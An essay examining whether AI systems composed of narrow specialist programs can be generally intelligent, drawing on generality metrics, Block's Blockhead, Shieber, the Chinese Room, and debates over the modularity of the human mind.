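Most discussions of general intelligence mix up how much a system can do with how evenly it can do it. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure the two separately. They plot a system's success rate against task difficulty and define capability as the area under the curve. They count a system as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

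Their measure of unevenness is called spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Here Ψ is capability, and M is the area under the curve after multiplying each success rate by its difficulty. Generality is 1/S, so a smaller spread S means more generality.

An assistant that can do every kind of task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, an M of 12.5 and a spread of 0, which makes it perfectly general. A composite whose specialists handle half of all kinds of task perfectly up to difficulty 10, and none of the other half, also has a capability of 5, but its M is 25 and its spread is 5. The two systems could have the same ordinary average score over the same tasks.

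Researchers had 48 people and 12 programs complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions did very well overall and solved some difficult series that fitted that pattern. But they failed on simple series with other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people.

The definition does not require learning, however. An engineer could add specialists for the missing half of the tasks, and the composite would be perfectly general up to difficulty 10. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that examiners can apply the same measures to what a system can learn, but their experiments cover only abilities the systems already had.

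The results also depend on how the examiner measures difficulty. When the researchers compared 419 programs for classifying iris flowers, a neural network was the most capable under one measure of difficulty and a much simpler statistical method was under another.

### 100 skills and 161,700 combinations

Writing a specialist for every combination of skills would be laborious even with ten abilities, and it soon becomes impractical. With 100 basic skills, the number of different sets of three is:

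(100 × 99 × 98) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 161,700

An engineer who wrote one program every working day would need more than 600 years to cover every set of three from the 100 skills. Not every set makes a sensible task, but covering even 1% of them would take more than six years. Adding a 101st skill would create another 4,950 sets.

A composite that can recombine its parts needs only the 100 original programs. Adding one more makes up to 4,950 new combinations possible without anyone writing a program for each. Some of these combinations will perform tasks that no engineer thought of, so a composite that completes those tasks is generalising in Chollet's developer-aware sense, even though every component is fixed.

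The difficulty moves to the router, which now has to act as an orchestrator. Suppose someone sends a photograph of a handwritten Danish recipe for four people and asks for an English version for six. The orchestrator has to work out that the request needs the programs for reading handwriting, translating and doing arithmetic, put them in a workable order, and give the arithmetic program only the quantities. If the system has 100 programs, there are 970,200 ways to choose three and put them in order. Trying one every second would take about 11 days, and the system would still need a way to recognise the right answer.

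Instead of trying every combination, the orchestrator could store a description of what each program accepts and returns, then look for a chain that leads from a photograph to English text. It would need only 100 descriptions, however many combinations there were. But it would also need the fact that increasing a recipe from four servings to six multiplies the flour by one and a half but not the baking time. None of the three programs contains that fact. Someone could add a cooking program, but the next request might need facts about knitting or train timetables.

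So recombination can take a composite well beyond the tasks its engineers listed if the orchestrator has broad knowledge of how the skills fit together. But it can't supply a missing skill. If the 100 programs can't read a knitting chart, alone or in combination, the system has to learn to read one.

### Training new specialists on demand

Suppose the composite also has a training program. When no existing component can do a task, the system collects examples, trains a new specialist and adds it to the router's list. The list can grow this way, although each specialist is still narrow.

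Chollet's definition of intelligence fits a composite system that makes its own specialists. He separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. One of his examples is an algorithm that creates and trains neural networks for games. The algorithm is the intelligent system, and each finished network is a skill program with no intelligence of its own. The specialists in such a composite can therefore be very narrow, since any intelligence belongs to the part that makes them.

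How much credit a trainer gets depends on how efficiently it learns new tasks. One that needed 45,000 years of play for every new game would score poorly, while one that produced a good player after a few dozen games would score well. Unlike a plain switchboard, a trainer may also use its existing specialists to learn faster, which is called transfer. For example, a program that reads musical notation might help it build one that reads guitar tablature.

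When a composite system lacks a specialist it needs, someone or something has to notice the gap, find suitable examples, decide what counts as success, and check the result. If an engineer does these things, the engineer has done part of the learning. Goertzel expects a generally intelligent system to handle problems quite different from those its creators anticipated. A composite would meet that condition only if it could do most of these steps itself.

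Legg and Hutter would score the whole system by how much reward it collected, regardless of who made the specialist. Slow training would still lower the score in environments where rewards come early. On either account, a composite that trains its own specialists can count as a general learner, though much of its generality would be in the orchestrator and the trainer.

### Are people general?

All these standards become much harder to meet if "general" means able to learn anything at all, and people might not meet them either. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is specialised. They say that evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and that people think they are general only because they can't perceive their blind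 spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, yet writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult.

Chollet gives more systematic evidence. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, which resembles ordinary navigation. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People can also solve puzzles that involve packing flat shapes, but they do less well in three dimensions and can barely do it in four.

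LeCun had been making this argument before the paper appeared. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis considers the brain general because, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer), it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

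Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, though he is right that a general system need not be good at everything. With unlimited time and memory, a program could learn a great many things by trying every possible solution in turn, and Legg and Hutter point out that succeeding this way might take little intelligence. People stand out because they learn many different things within a lifetime, from little experience. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", so much of the dispute is about whether to call that range general.

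Part of their case rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. To illustrate the idea, suppose one rule predicts that the third digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s will match the second, and another predicts that it will differ. Each rule is right for four of the eight possible three-digit sequences, so if all eight are equally likely, neither rule is better.

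Now let 1 stand for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. Where the weather tends to persist, the first rule does better. The theorem no longer applies, because the sequences are not equally likely. Hernández-Orallo says people usually misunderstand the theorem for this reason. It assumes, roughly, that a problem and its opposite are equally probable, which is implausible for real-world problems. Legg and Hutter defend their formula in the same way, since it gives simple environments more weight.

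The theorem proves that a learner needs some assumptions about the problems it will face, but not that those assumptions must be narrow, that people are specialists, or that one system can't learn everything people can. It also gives no reason to prefer composites over single models, because a router with a thousand specialists would also do no better than guessing when averaged over every possible problem.

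Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument, which is that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They conclude that an AI that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. But learning one task can help with another, and the researchers acknowledge that training on several tasks at once helps when the tasks have a common structure and hurts when they compete. Whether specialists beat one broad model therefore depends on the tasks and has to be tested by experiment.

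"AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The paper proposes measuring it by how quickly it acquires new skills, but doesn't specify what counts as useful or how fast is fast enough.

They want developers to build the strongest specialists available and, where necessary, to combine them into composite systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". This complicates their own measure, speed of adaptation, because if engineers have to redesign the coordination for each new task, the result partly reflects how fast the engineers work. A fair test would start timing when the composite system received an unfamiliar task, and would not let engineers intervene until it had finished.

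## Can a system's inner workings disqualify it?

Morris and colleagues judge "capabilities, not processes", so they give two systems with the same abilities the same rating, however the systems work. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. He called this view psychologism. If he is right, a collection of narrow programs could pass every test of breadth and learning and still not count as generally intelligent, because of how it produces its answers. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not how clever a system is.

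### Aunt Bertha's conversations

Block's target was a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he improved the definition by leaving them out. On the improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that meets the definition:

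1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far.
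4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
5. But all it does is look up lines. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies is the programmers' own, much as Chollet says of bought skill.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

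Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that philosophers generally agree it would not be intelligent. Block, however, rules out only one kind of processing and doesn't require any particular kind. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

### How long a table could last

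Suppose the keyboard has 50 characters and the opening message is 100 characters long, or about 20 words. There are 50¹⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10¹⁷⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if each atom could store one reply, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ universes.

That figure includes much gibberish, which a single stock reply could cover. English carries only about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, likely 100-character messages. A table for those would fit in the universe. But the number doubles with each additional character and passes 10⁸⁰ after about 266 characters, so leaving out the gibberish extends the feasible message length by only a few sentences.

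Block suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. According to the essay *GAZP vs. GLUT*, a table for twenty remarks of ten words each in Basic English would have 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries if it included every possible string of words.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of calculation to defend the Turing test. There are about 2ᵇ possible conversations that carry b bits, so a machine that memorises replies needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber's *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) puts the capacity of the universe at 10¹²⁰ bits, then generously raises the figure to 10²⁰⁰. Even that would cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

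His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also accounts for the time signals take to cross such a large machine, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A memorizing machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre could converse for less than six seconds. A machine that converses sensibly for longer must be producing its replies in some more compact way than storing them all.

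A machine might also pass one test by luck. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares testing to throwing darts at random to estimate how much of a board is red. If a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability that it gets through more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber says this defeats Block's argument against the test but doesn't prove that every machine that passes is intelligent.

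Block expected the objection that his machine was impossible, and he estimated that an hour's conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He answered that a definition has to hold in every logically possible case, including cases that physics forbids. If someone defined gold as any heavy yellow metal, an imaginary heavy yellow metal with different atoms would refute the definition. Block also argued that defining intelligence as replying sensibly without exponential storage or search concedes his point, because it adds a condition on the machine's inner workings.

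Shieber grants that Block is right in principle, but claims that a conversation can show whether a machine meets the extra condition, given some very weak assumptions about physics. The two positions are compatible because Block's is about what intelligence is, while Shieber's is about what a test can establish about machines that could exist.

People who care mainly about effects may not mind whether a machine thinks. If Blockhead gave sound medical advice for an hour, the patient would benefit as much as from a doctor's advice. After the hour, though, Blockhead would have no advice to give, because its lookup table would have no more entries. Nobody can test a real system on every input, so even someone who judges only by capability can use its inner workings as evidence of how it will handle untested inputs.

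### Relaying a grandmaster's moves

Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He seems to play brilliantly, but the games are no evidence of his intelligence, because the grandmasters chose all the moves. Shieber notes that a machine could similarly pass a Turing test by relaying the judge's questions to someone else.

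When the router in a switchboard forwards a chess position to Stockfish, it does what Jones does. A good move is evidence that the composite system can play chess, because Stockfish is part of that system, but it is not evidence that the router can.

The complaint about borrowed intelligence also fits Stockfish less well than it fits Blockhead. Blockhead's programmers thought of all its replies before the conversation began, but nobody thought of Stockfish's move in a position no one had seen before. Block accepts that a machine's intelligence can be its own if its designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. A switchboard borrows intelligence mostly in its routing, since an engineer chose the destinations.

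Block's deepest objection is that Blockhead's processing is too simple, not that its intelligence is borrowed from its programmers. He says in a footnote that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from, would be just as unintelligent. Block says that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. His argument therefore clearly rules out a table of replies, but it doesn't settle whether a switchboard, which connects complicated programs in very simple ways, is intelligent.

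### From a table to a planner

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a more exact way to compare a table with other designs. He defines a system's intelligence density as

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in predicting another. Choi is mainly interested in what happens to the density as the range of inputs grows.

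A table that multiplies whole numbers up to 100 takes about 70,000 bits, and every larger number needs more entries, so its density falls towards zero. The method children learn at school takes about 800 bits and works for numbers of any length, so its density keeps rising. An electronic circuit for addition falls between these two, because it needs about twice as many parts to handle numbers twice as long, so its density stays level. In Choi's terms, the table memorises, the school method knows multiplication, and the circuit computes sums without knowing addition.

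Choi's comparison extends to composites. Suppose a switchboard has m programs, each with a description of c bits and N independent outputs. Choi adds the logarithms for separate domains, so, ignoring the router, the density is (m × log N) / (m × c), or log N / c, and adding another program doesn't change it. Each program may know its own domain, but the switchboard as a whole behaves like the circuit as the range of tasks grows.

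| How the system covers more cases | Choi's example | Composite version |
|---|---|---|
| Stores another answer | Multiplication table | List of replies |
| Adds another part | Addition circuit | Switchboard |
| Applies the same rule again | School multiplication | Orchestrator that plans |

An orchestrator moves up a grade if it can chain the same programs together by applying one planning rule repeatedly. The number of possible outputs then grows with the length of the request, while the description of the system stays the same length. Choi holds that performing any task consists of selecting the right functions and ordering them correctly, which is what an orchestrator does.

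Compression alone would not make a system general. If 100 programs shared one arithmetic routine instead of each having a copy, the system would be smaller but could do nothing new. The top grade does not guarantee generality either, since the school method of multiplication receives it and is still narrow. Choi's measure separates rules from memorised answers, and it counts outputs without checking whether they are correct. To approach general intelligence, a composite would need a planning rule that worked across many kinds of task.

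Someone could build a version of Block's puzzle. Suppose an orchestrator has 100 programs and runs three different ones in sequence for each request. An engineer could replace its planning rule with a stored list of all 970,200 possible sequences and the requests each one suits. If both systems recognised requests equally well, they might behave identically. The list would fit on a phone, so Shieber's physical limits would not rule it out. Requests that took ten different programs would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so an examiner could expose the list by setting longer tasks.

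Examiners could also withhold some of the combinations while an orchestrator is being built, then test it on those. A stored list would have no entries for them, while a good planner should do about as well as if none had been withheld. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) uses a similar experiment to argue that language models are more than look-up tables. Researchers trained a model on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then retrained it on records that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. Tested on ordinary games, the retrained model made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original.

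Some systems fall between a list and a rule. Yetman describes an imaginary translation program that has learned the French for "kitten" but not for "kitty". It compares pairs of letters, finds that "kitty" resembles "kitten", and correctly answers *chaton*, but it would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*. Yetman argues that even this program is more than a plain table, because it uses learned features of its input. A router that matched each request to the most similar one on its list would handle some new requests and make the same kind of mistake on others.

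A single system can also change from one method to another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network first memorised answers, then developed a general method, and finally removed the memorised part. A test using only its training questions could have failed to reveal the change, because both methods answer those correctly.

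### The Chinese Room

Even if a composite handles unfamiliar combinations, someone might object that it can't be intelligent because none of its parts is. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle imagines an English speaker alone in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

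The systems reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system. The man, the rulebook and his notes may together understand Chinese, although no single part does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

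Searle's rejoinder assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, which a defender of the systems reply can deny. Someone could memorise a chess program as rules about meaningless symbols and carry it out by hand. He might sincerely say that he couldn't play chess, while the procedure beat strong players. This doesn't prove that the procedure understands chess, but it shows that what the man knows about himself is a poor guide to what the whole system can do. Searle accepts from the start that the room's answers are excellent, so his argument is no objection to definitions of general intelligence based on performance.

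Choi rejects Searle's conclusion without adopting the systems reply. There are infinitely many arithmetic questions in Chinese, so a finite rulebook that could answer any of them would have to contain general methods. Choi therefore locates the knowledge in the rulebook rather than in the whole room. By analogy, one would look for a composite system's knowledge in its general planning rule.

The systems reply shows that a whole made of narrow parts could be intelligent, but not that any particular one is. A defender could use the same reply to argue that a room containing only Blockhead's table is intelligent. Block thinks a system run by people blindly following rules would be intelligent if the causal relations among its states mirrored those among our own mental states, and not otherwise. By that standard, judging a composite requires knowing how the human mind is organised.

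## Is the human mind itself made of narrow modules?

People are the usual standard for general intelligence. If their minds consisted entirely of narrow parts, being built from such parts would not by itself disqualify a system from being generally intelligent. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how much of the mind consists of modules, or specialised parts, and they don't all define "module" the same way.

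### Illusions that knowledge can't correct

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that some parts of the mind can't use what the person knows.

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) separates the old idea that the mind has distinct faculties from his own narrower claim that some of them are modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine marks by which he recognised one:

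| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a restricted subject matter | Recognising faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central access | The person can't observe its intermediate steps | Listeners are aware of what a sentence means, but not of how they worked it out |
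| Speed | It takes about half a second or less | People can repeat speech about a quarter of a second after hearing it |
| Informational encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere in the mind | The Müller-Lyer illusion |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and cheap to compute | "Dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own brain circuits | Detecting motion |
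| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can impair it and little else | Losing the ability to recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It appears on a similar schedule in all normal children | Single words at about 12 months |

A module needs most of these features to some degree, and Fodor considered encapsulation the most important. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer that can use only its own database and current input from the senses.

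Fodor thought a module could be complex and still, like a reflex, be cut off from much of what a person knows. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards someone's eyes, the person blinks, because the blink reflex has no access to beliefs about the friend. Seeing takes far more computation than blinking, since the visual system has to work out the layout of a scene from an image that many different scenes could have produced. This requires some background information, such as how distance affects apparent size. But illusions persist even when people know about them, which suggests that the visual system can't use everything they know. Fodor thought this limit was useful, because an animal that saw what it hoped to see would be unlikely to survive for long.

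The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that perception is rarely encapsulated. One of his examples is the McGurk effect. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". A defender of modules can answer that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and lip movements. That answer doesn't work for another illusion, in which people see one flash, hear two beeps and report two flashes, because a specialised system for combining flashes with beeps is implausible.

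Expectations also affect what people hear. When a cough replaces the first sound of "*eel" in "The *eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel". If the last word is "orange" instead, they hear "peel". Both are English words, so a module containing only a vocabulary could not choose between them.

Fodor set three conditions for a counterexample. The information must come from outside the module's own database, it must change perception rather than a later judgement, and it must affect the system that normally does the perceiving rather than a backup for poor signals. The cough example arguably fails the last condition, since the cough wipes out part of the signal. Other cases fail the second because they concern judgement. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study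 that asked participants to report only how far away the target looked.

It remains unsettled whether perception is fully encapsulated, meaning that it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows, but a component can be narrow either way. A face-recognition program that can look up who is expected at a meeting is still narrow. Whether the mind is made of narrow components depends more on how reasoning works than on how perception does.

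### Can a module decide what to believe?

In Fodor's account, perceptual modules pass their results to central systems, which we use to decide what to believe and do. He argued that central systems can't be modules because of two features of belief.

Belief is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fodor's example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only people could find the connection. Belief is also Quinean (Fodor named the property after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that the support for a belief depends partly on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity.

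Fodor concluded that the mind's central systems, which form beliefs, are not modular, because they can draw on anything a person knows. Suppose a man comes home to a wet kitchen floor. A plumbing module could attribute the water only to a leak. The man might also remember that the dog had a bath today, that his daughter owns a water pistol, or that his neighbour has a key and offered to water the plants. He then settles on the explanation that best fits everything else he believes. An encapsulated system can't do this, because it has no access to relevant facts stored elsewhere in the mind.

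He based this account of belief on scientific reasoning, which is an imperfect comparison because scientists have years to find connections and many colleagues to help, while someone looking at a wet floor considers a handful of possibilities. But the argument requires only that people can sometimes use a fact from an unrelated subject, and they plainly can.

If Fodor is right, the mind resembles a general orchestrator with narrow tools. Its modules supply information about the world, but the central part makes human intelligence general. His account therefore doesn't support the idea that narrow components could produce generality by themselves. Fodor admitted that he couldn't explain how the central part works, and doubted that anyone soon would.

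### Massive modularity

Others argued that thinking is modular too, a view called massive modularity. Its supporters include the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. They differ over how much of the mind is modular, and Carruthers called his version *Moderately Massive Modularity*. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) lists proposed modules for number, fear, jealousy, recognising relatives and understanding other people's thoughts, among others.

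One argument for massive modularity comes from evolution. Human ancestors repeatedly had to find food, avoid predators and choose mates. If a specialised mechanism solves each of these problems faster and more reliably than a general one, natural selection should have produced many specialised mechanisms, just as it produced a heart and a liver. Carruthers adds that a complex organism can evolve only if natural selection can change its parts separately.

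Critics question both arguments. Some traits can't change separately. The number of lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the two sides of the body symmetrical. The philosopher Richard Samuels suggests that a few general problem solvers with a library of specialised information could do as well as many specialised mechanisms. The comparison with organs is also weaker than it looks, because people learn new skills such as driving and chess, while a heart's function stays the same.

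Another argument for narrow modules is that the number of possibilities grows rapidly as a system considers more facts, a problem called combinatorial explosion. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or more than a billion. A mechanism for choosing food that considered only five of them would have 32 cases to handle. Because its purpose is narrow, it could have evolved to consider just the five facts that matter for choosing food.

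This shows that a mind has to ignore most of what it knows at any moment, but a general system can do that too. As Samuels points out, having access to information doesn't mean searching through all of it. Someone in a library of a million books can use the catalogue and read only two. A general system would still need a good way to select the relevant information, and nobody in the debate has a full account of how people do it.

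The best-known evidence for a module in reasoning comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people see cards with information on both sides and choose which ones to turn over to check a rule. In one version, the rule is that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People asked to think as workers tend to look for someone who worked 15 years and got no pension, while those asked to think as the employer tend to look for someone who got a pension without working that long.

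The rule is the same in both cases, but only the workers' choice tests it, because the rule doesn't forbid early pensions. Cosmides and Tooby explain such results by a module for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. But a general reasoner that considered what an employer would want to know might make the same choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchanges also have other social difficulties, which would be unexpected if the ability had its own module.

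Supporters of massive modularity avoid Fodor's argument about belief by redefining "module". Carruthers gives up strict encapsulation, so a module can use some information from elsewhere in the mind, though not all of it. Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation: each processes a certain kind of input to do a certain job. They compare such a module to an internet search engine, which has access to the whole web but performs one specialised task.

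### The mind's own router

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor raised a different objection, called the input problem. Suppose a mind has one module for thinking about triangles and another for thinking about squares. Something has to sort the shapes and send each to the correct module. If a single mechanism does this, it must accept both triangles and squares, so it is less specialised than either module. If each module has its own sorter, the sorters can only respond to shapes that something has already marked as triangles or squares. *The Mind Almost Works That Way* describes the result as a choice between a mechanism that isn't modular and an infinite regress.

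The senses don't end the regress, even though every input has to come through them. They handle every subject the mind thinks about, so if they did the sorting, they would be the least specialised part of the mind. They also don't label what they detect. A friend taking the last biscuit looks much the same whether she is cheating, joking or accepting an offer made an hour ago. To send only the cheating to a cheater-detection module, the mind would first have to tell it apart from the other cases, which is most of what the module is supposed to do.

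The router in a composite AI system has the same problem. It can easily sort requests by form, but it needs wide knowledge to sort them by meaning.

However, Fodor's example shows only that modules are not all equally specialised. A mechanism that accepts triangles and squares is more general than one that accepts only triangles, but it is still very narrow. To show that the mind has a fully general part, Fodor also needs the point about meaning.

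H. Clark Barrett's *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005) proposes a design that needs no router. It compares modules to enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule but act only on those that fit them. Modules would likewise share a pool of information. Each would process only the items that matched its template and return the results for other modules to use. A module could also tag an item, which would change how other modules treated it. Barrett and Kurzban point out that eyes and ears work without a router. Light and sound reach both, but eyes respond only to light and ears only to sound.

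An engineer could build a composite system this way by sending every request to every program and having each respond only to requests that match its template. This works well when requests differ in form, as light and sound do, but less well when they differ only in meaning. If a system had 1,000 programs and each wrongly responded to 1% of requests, an average request would get about ten mistaken responses. The system would then need a way to choose among the programs that responded. A simple rule, such as picking the closest match, might be enough for easy cases, but for harder ones either the templates or the rule would need to reflect a good deal of knowledge about the world.

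Barrett's design answers the claim that a wholly modular mind is impossible, but it doesn't show that people have one. Collins (2005), in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, also rejects Fodor's argument that massive modularity defeats itself. Collins separates that argument from the empirical problem of how the mind assigns inputs to modules. Any theory that gives the mind specialised parts has to solve that problem, including Fodor's own.

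### Finding a toy after being turned around

Even if every input reaches the right module, the mind still has to combine what the modules produce. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers asks how modules could produce distinctively human thought, and suggests that language joins their outputs. One module might represent the colour of a wall and another the shape of a room, and the phrase "left of the blue wall" would combine the two.

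The psychologists Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke tested this idea in experiments published in 1994 with children aged 18 to 24 months. Each child watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, was turned around with eyes covered until disoriented, and then looked for the toy.

When all the walls are white, the room's shape narrows the search to two corners. If the toy is in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner looks the same, so even someone who uses the shape perfectly will choose correctly only half the time. The children divided their searches about equally between these two corners and mostly avoided the others, so they were using the shape.

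The researchers then made one short wall blue, which distinguished the two corners. Adults went to the correct one, but the children still searched both about equally. Rats had made similar errors in earlier experiments. Hermer and Spelke suggested that children and rats reorient themselves with an encapsulated module that uses only the shape of their surroundings.

In 1999, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson tested whether adults used language to combine the colour with the shape. Adults did the same task while repeating recorded speech as they heard it, which kept their language abilities busy. They searched the two corners about equally, like the children. When they clapped along to a rhythm instead, they used the blue wall. Further tests showed that adults repeating speech could still notice and remember both the colour and the shape. They apparently failed only to combine them, as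 Carruthers's theory predicts.

Later experiments weakened this conclusion. In 2002, Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe compared a room the size of the original, about 4 by 6 feet, with one of 8 by 12 feet. Young children ignored the coloured wall in the small room but used it in the large one. Their language ability was the same in both rooms, so a lack of language can't explain the errors. In the same year, Sovrano, Bisazza and Vallortigara reported that fish could use a blue wall together with the shape of a tank.

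Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the adult experiment in 2008 with several changes. Repeating speech stopped adults from using the coloured wall only if nobody had told them what the task would be. A competing spatial task that involved no speech interfered at least as much. In a larger room, neither task stopped them from using the wall. Ratliff and Newcombe proposed that people weigh shape and colour according to how reliable and noticeable each is, so a distant wall might count for more than one within arm's reach.

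Language therefore isn't necessary for combining colour with shape, though it may help people combine other kinds of information. The results also don't prove that a general mechanism combines the cues, since a specialised navigation system could use both. Anyone testing a composite AI system could repeat the early experimenters' mistake, because a system that fails to combine two components' results in one setting may succeed in another.

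Even if Carruthers's proposal were correct, it would only partly support the claim that narrow components can make up a general intelligence, because a language system that can combine the outputs of any modules, on any subject, has a very wide range. It would resemble the language model at the centre of many composites, which is the part least likely to be narrow.

### Modules as products of development

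The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith accepted that adults have specialised systems but doubted that children are born with them. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she argued that infants start with slight biases, such as a tendency to attend to certain kinds of input, and that experience gradually turns these into modules as the child develops.

Karmiloff-Smith later studied Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that many researchers had treated as evidence for inborn modules. Adults with the syndrome often speak well but have great difficulty with numbers, as if the condition had spared a language module and damaged a number module. In 1999, she and her colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome to people with Down's syndrome. Among adults, the Williams group had better vocabularies and the Down's group did better with numbers. Among toddlers, the two groups were equally behind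 in vocabulary, and the Williams group did better at telling small numbers of objects apart.

If the syndrome simply damaged one inborn module and spared another, the toddlers should have had the same pattern of strengths as the adults. The reversal suggests that the adult pattern develops over years, as children with different early abilities learn in different ways. It doesn't show that infants begin with a single general learning system, since several specialised systems could also change with development.

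The Müller-Lyer illusion also depends on experience. Adults in Western countries are more susceptible to it than adults elsewhere, and hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune. But someone who grew up seeing the illusion still sees it after learning that the lines are equal. A system can therefore be encapsulated in an adult even though childhood experience helped to form it.

If a broad learning process builds a person's modules, the person's generality might come from that process rather than from the finished modules. An engineer who copied the modules one by one into an AI system would reproduce the specialised skills but not the process that produced them. An AI system that trains its own specialised components would be a closer match to the human mind.

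### What each side needs "module" to mean

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the whole dispute rests on a confusion between levels of analysis. People can describe a mind at the intentional level as an agent with beliefs and desires, at the functional level as mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, or at the implementational level as physical parts such as neurons. These descriptions are compatible, just as descriptions of ice cream by its taste, its vanilla molecules and the physics of its particles are.

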